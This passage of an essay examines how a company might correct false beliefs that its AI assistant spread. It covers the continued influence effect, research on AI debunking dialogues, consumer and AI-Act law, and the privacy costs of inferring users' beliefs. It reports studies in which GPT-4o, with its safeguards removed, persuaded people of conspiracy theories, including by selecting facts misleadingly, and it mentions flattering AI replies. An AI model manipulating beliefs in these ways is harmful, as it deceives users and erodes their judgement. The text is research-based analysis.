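| Tell only people the monitor flags | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

The better policy depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Of the 8,000 people the monitor doesn't flag, 800, or one in ten, are misled. Telling the unflagged people too is therefore better unless a needless message does more than a ninth as much harm as leaving a misled person uncorrected. A needless message about a clinic wastes a few seconds, while a missed correction could leave somebody without treatment, so the company should tell everyone, which also means it doesn't have to guess what anyone believes.

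Needless corrections can do more harm in other cases. People who never read the original statement may first learn of the false claim from the correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that repetition makes a claim seem more accurate, even to people who know the subject well. If the assistant had accused a named neighbour of theft, sending everyone a correction might spread the accusation further.

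A correction should name the mistake. A vague warning, such as "some of our answers last week were wrong", would avoid repeating the false claim but might make people doubt things that are true. Meyer, Enders and colleagues asked people to reflect on their reservations about something they believed. This weakened belief in conspiracy theories, but it weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much.

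Even a complete list of recipients would leave out friends they told and machines that copied the claim. Adding a correction note to the copies may not be enough. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), which examines how AI-written errors re-enter later AI writing, warns that the concrete details of an error can remain in a text that no longer presents it as true. The next system to read the text may repeat those details.

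### What a retraction leaves behind

People who accept a correction may still reason from the original claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. They then read that there is no evidence against the company. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility.

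There are two main explanations. One is that people build a mental picture of what happened and don't fully revise it, partly because removing the cause would leave a gap. The other is that they remember both the original claim and the retraction, but the claim comes to mind easily while the retraction takes effort to recall.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the first explanation with 435 people who read a version of the waterworks story. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading each statement, and others only afterwards. Schaper and Bayen also asked questions during the story to find out how participants understood the events.

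When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser made the false claim more influential and a credible retractor made it less so. Credibility had these effects largely by changing how participants understood the story. When participants learned about the sources only afterwards, credibility made no difference. This supports the idea that people fail to revise their picture of events, although Hey and colleagues also found some effects that this idea could not explain. For the company, the results suggest that telling users later that the assistant is unreliable would do little to change what they had already concluded. The correction should also make clear at the start that it comes from a source people have reason to trust, such as the clinic.

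A correction also works better if it offers another explanation. Saying that the clinic has moved to the next street, rather than only that it has not closed, explains the locked door that somebody may have seen. But Hey and colleagues note that even an alternative explanation often fails to remove the false claim's effect entirely. The user who now distrusts the city's health service may accept that the clinic is open but still distrust the service, having forgotten why.

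Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, which found that corrections reduce the effects of misinformation but don't erase them. Another meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín, combined 75 studies of false claims about science and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion.

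The effect also varies with what the claim is about. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments in which participants read something bad about a person and then a retraction. The claim badly damaged their impression of the person. A small part of that damage remained after the retraction in only one experiment, and the other two showed no sign of any remaining.

Some corrections wear off. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks, although fact-checks tested in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom were still improving people's beliefs two weeks later. A company that surveyed its users the day after sending a correction could easily conclude that it had repaired the damage, even if the damage would soon return.

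### Asking people what they believe, then answering

People who correct a claim usually don't know why their audience believes it. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, quoted in *Conversations with AI chatbots can reduce and reverse conspiracy theory beliefs*, says that anyone trying to debunk a belief normally has to guess what people believe. A chatbot can ask each person what they believe and why.

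In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which tried to refute the reasons they had given, while others discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations averaged about eight minutes.

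In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

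In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers about possible problems with an article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released a corrected dataset, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The dataset's summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

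A larger set of experiments by the same three researchers gives further support. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report that belief fell by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The results include these:

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
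|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiments could have missed smaller differences, since the comparisons in the first one could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 6 or 7 points. Still, a company could probably achieve much of the benefit with a single message that answered the user's own reasons for the belief. Trust in AI helped but was not essential. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people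 in which such conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human.

Many false beliefs form just after an event, when facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations with an AI within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories about the events fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation and about 6 points relative to reading a list of the known facts, so it seems to help to respond to what a person has said. One to two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life, but the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on belief in conspiracy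 theories about a later attack on a church.

### Repairing damage that an AI has just done

These participants already held their false beliefs when they arrived, whereas *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs that an AI had strengthened minutes earlier. The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for it. Average belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Average belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

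One participant who talked to the standard version of GPT-4o was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correcting model had a record of exactly what the first one had said, and it reached people before they had made decisions or told their friends. As with the DISARM warnings, some participants may have lowered their ratings only to avoid looking gullible. The fall below the starting point also doesn't show that the correction was accurate. Nearly all the theories were false, so lower ratings were usually better, but if a correction overshot in the same way on a true claim, it could leave people doubting it.

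Waiting for complaints would not be enough here either. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than one that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose more after using it.

Who delivers the correction may affect how much people trust the source that misled them. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself then corrected the mistake. All three reduced the false belief about equally, though with 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, and at 4.8 when the web page or the expert chatbot did.

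A company would like to keep its users' trust, but users are better off trusting a chatbot only as much as its record justifies. If a chatbot is often wrong about clinics, an apology that restores people's confidence in it leaves them more vulnerable to its next mistake.

Relying on AI for corrections may also weaken people's own judgement. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. This is a small study of one task, but it suggests that correcting people's beliefs may not make them harder to mislead.

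### What the law looks at instead

Like the company, a court or regulator cannot observe what 10,000 people believe. Consumer law mostly avoids this problem by judging what a business said or did by its likely effect on an imagined customer.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The Commission does not have to prove that any particular customer held a false belief.

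The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses a similar test, based on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive this person and to cause them to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. It can be misleading even if every statement is correct. This matters for AI because Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when they told it to use only accurate information. It did so partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a regulator would miss if they checked each sentence separately.

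The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
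- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, say that the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The preamble to the Act adds that a company need not have intended the harm.

None of these tests requires observing a belief, but both European rules depend on what people would otherwise have decided, which nobody can observe either. Regulators can still apply these rules because they need to show only what is likely, and can use evidence about groups, such as a randomised trial in which one version of an assistant led more people to buy a risky investment.

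The tests also leave out a good deal of epistemic harm:

- **False beliefs that lead to no decision.** Someone who wrongly believes for years that their late father was a thief may never act on it. If false beliefs are bad in themselves, this is a serious harm, but it changes no purchase and distorts no behaviour.
- **False beliefs outside commerce.** Consumer law covers what businesses do to customers. It does not normally cover a chatbot user who comes away with a false belief about an election.
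- **Honest mistakes.** The assistant that misreported the clinic used no manipulative or deceptive technique, so the AI Act's ban would probably not apply, however much harm followed.
- **Unusual listeners.** A reply that confirms a delusion might not mislead a reasonable person. The directive partly allows for this by judging some practices from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group, if the business could reasonably foresee the effect on it.
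- **Flattering interpretations.** Li and colleagues imagine a user who doubts a risky investment, and an AI that replies that visionary leaders see volatility as the cost of entry for dominance. The reply states no checkable falsehood, and American courts often treat vague boasts as something no reasonable person relies on.
- **Damage to machines' beliefs.** An AI agent that stores a false claim is not a consumer. The law becomes relevant only if a person or business suffers as a result.

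These gaps are partly deliberate. A general law against causing false beliefs would require officials to decide what is true on every subject and would make careless conversation illegal.

### Who was harmed, and who should pay

Showing that a company harmed its users is easier than showing which ones it harmed. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of people who use an assistant come to believe, wrongly, that their insurance covers floods, compared with 20% of people who don't use it. Among 10,000 users, 3,000 will hold the false belief, and about 2,000 would have held it without the assistant. The assistant has therefore misled at least 1,000 people.

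Now one of the 3,000 sues the company after a flood. If the assistant never talked anybody out of the belief, the chance that it caused this person's belief is one in three. Civil courts in English-speaking countries usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so without further evidence all 3,000 could lose their cases, even though the company misled a third of them. An individual might still win with a transcript in which they wrote, "I thought I wasn't covered, but you've convinced me." A regulator who can fine the company for its overall effect doesn't need to show which people it misled.

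Another approach is to judge how much care a company took, whatever its users believed. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite a proposed moral duty to take care not to cause false beliefs through one's behaviour, statements or omissions. An investigator could check whether the company had tested the assistant on questions about opening hours, and how soon it sent corrections after finding the mistake. They report that most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to hold the people who design or deploy a system responsible for meeting this duty, not the system.

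Judging a company by the care it takes also has a weakness, because the company could follow every procedure and still mislead many people. Nobody will find out that the procedures don't work unless someone measures what users believe.

### Whether anyone should try to read beliefs

The obvious remedy is to infer beliefs more accurately. In the clinic example, a perfect monitor would find all 2,000 misled people and bother nobody else. It could also detect the user who had lost faith in the health service and needed more than a message about the clinic's new address. Without such monitoring, harm that users don't report would stay hidden.

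Mental privacy is a person's interest in controlling who finds out what they think. Continuously inferring people's beliefs would reduce that control even if nobody misused the results. People ask assistants about illnesses, marriages and politics partly because they expect no judgement, and they might stop if they knew a company was keeping a record of their mistaken beliefs. The record would also contain errors, and someone the monitor had wrongly labelled a conspiracy theorist might struggle to disprove it.

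The same information would also help a manipulator. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that the more someone knows about a person, the easier it is to find ways of influencing them. In experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues estimated how far apart an AI could push people's beliefs by arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. Someone with such estimates could send either corrections or lies to the people most likely to accept them.

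Covert inference would expose people who had never said what they believed. A defender of inference could correctly reply that manipulators don't need it, since GPT-4o misled people effectively after asking what they thought, but those people had chosen to answer.

Privacy law protects information about beliefs unevenly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. That might cover an estimate that someone believes vaccines are a government plot, but probably not an estimate that they believe a clinic has closed. California added neural data to its list of sensitive information in 2024 but excluded anything inferred from non-neural information, so the rule would cover a brain scan but not a guess about the same belief based on a year of chat logs.

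Companies can learn much of what they need without a file on each person's beliefs, starting by asking for consent. An assistant that has given out wrong information could say so and offer to discuss anything the user had concluded from it. Users who accepted would give the reasons that make a tailored correction work, and those who declined would still have received the facts. Consent is a weaker basis for constant monitoring. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people may not understand an AI system well enough to give informed consent, and may have no comparable alternative if they refuse.

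The company could also ask 400 randomly chosen recipients whether the clinic is open. If 80 say it has closed, about 20% of all recipients probably believe this, give or take 4 percentage points. That is enough to justify writing to everyone. A second sample a month later would show whether the correction had lasted. The usual errors in self-reports apply, and people who ignore surveys may differ from those who answer, but the company does not learn what any individual among the other 9,600 believes.

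It can even avoid learning what the 400 believe. In a method called randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" whatever they believe. If *p* is the share who hold the belief, the expected share of "yes" answers is

1/2 + *p*/2

If 60% say "yes", *p* must be 20%. A "yes" from any one person doesn't prove that they hold the belief, because the coin may have produced it. The coin also makes the estimate less precise, so the company in this example would have to ask 2,400 people instead of 400 to match the precision of asking directly. The method suits embarrassing or dangerous beliefs better than beliefs about clinics, which few people mind revealing.

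None of these methods identifies the people who still need help, so they work best where a correction can go to everyone. They also don't determine how the answers are used afterwards. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish data used to train a predictive model from data used to target a person. A company could keep a promise never to use volunteers' answers to target those volunteers, and still train a model on what a few thousand of them believed and how they wrote. It could then use the model to guess the beliefs of millions of people who had never agreed to take part.
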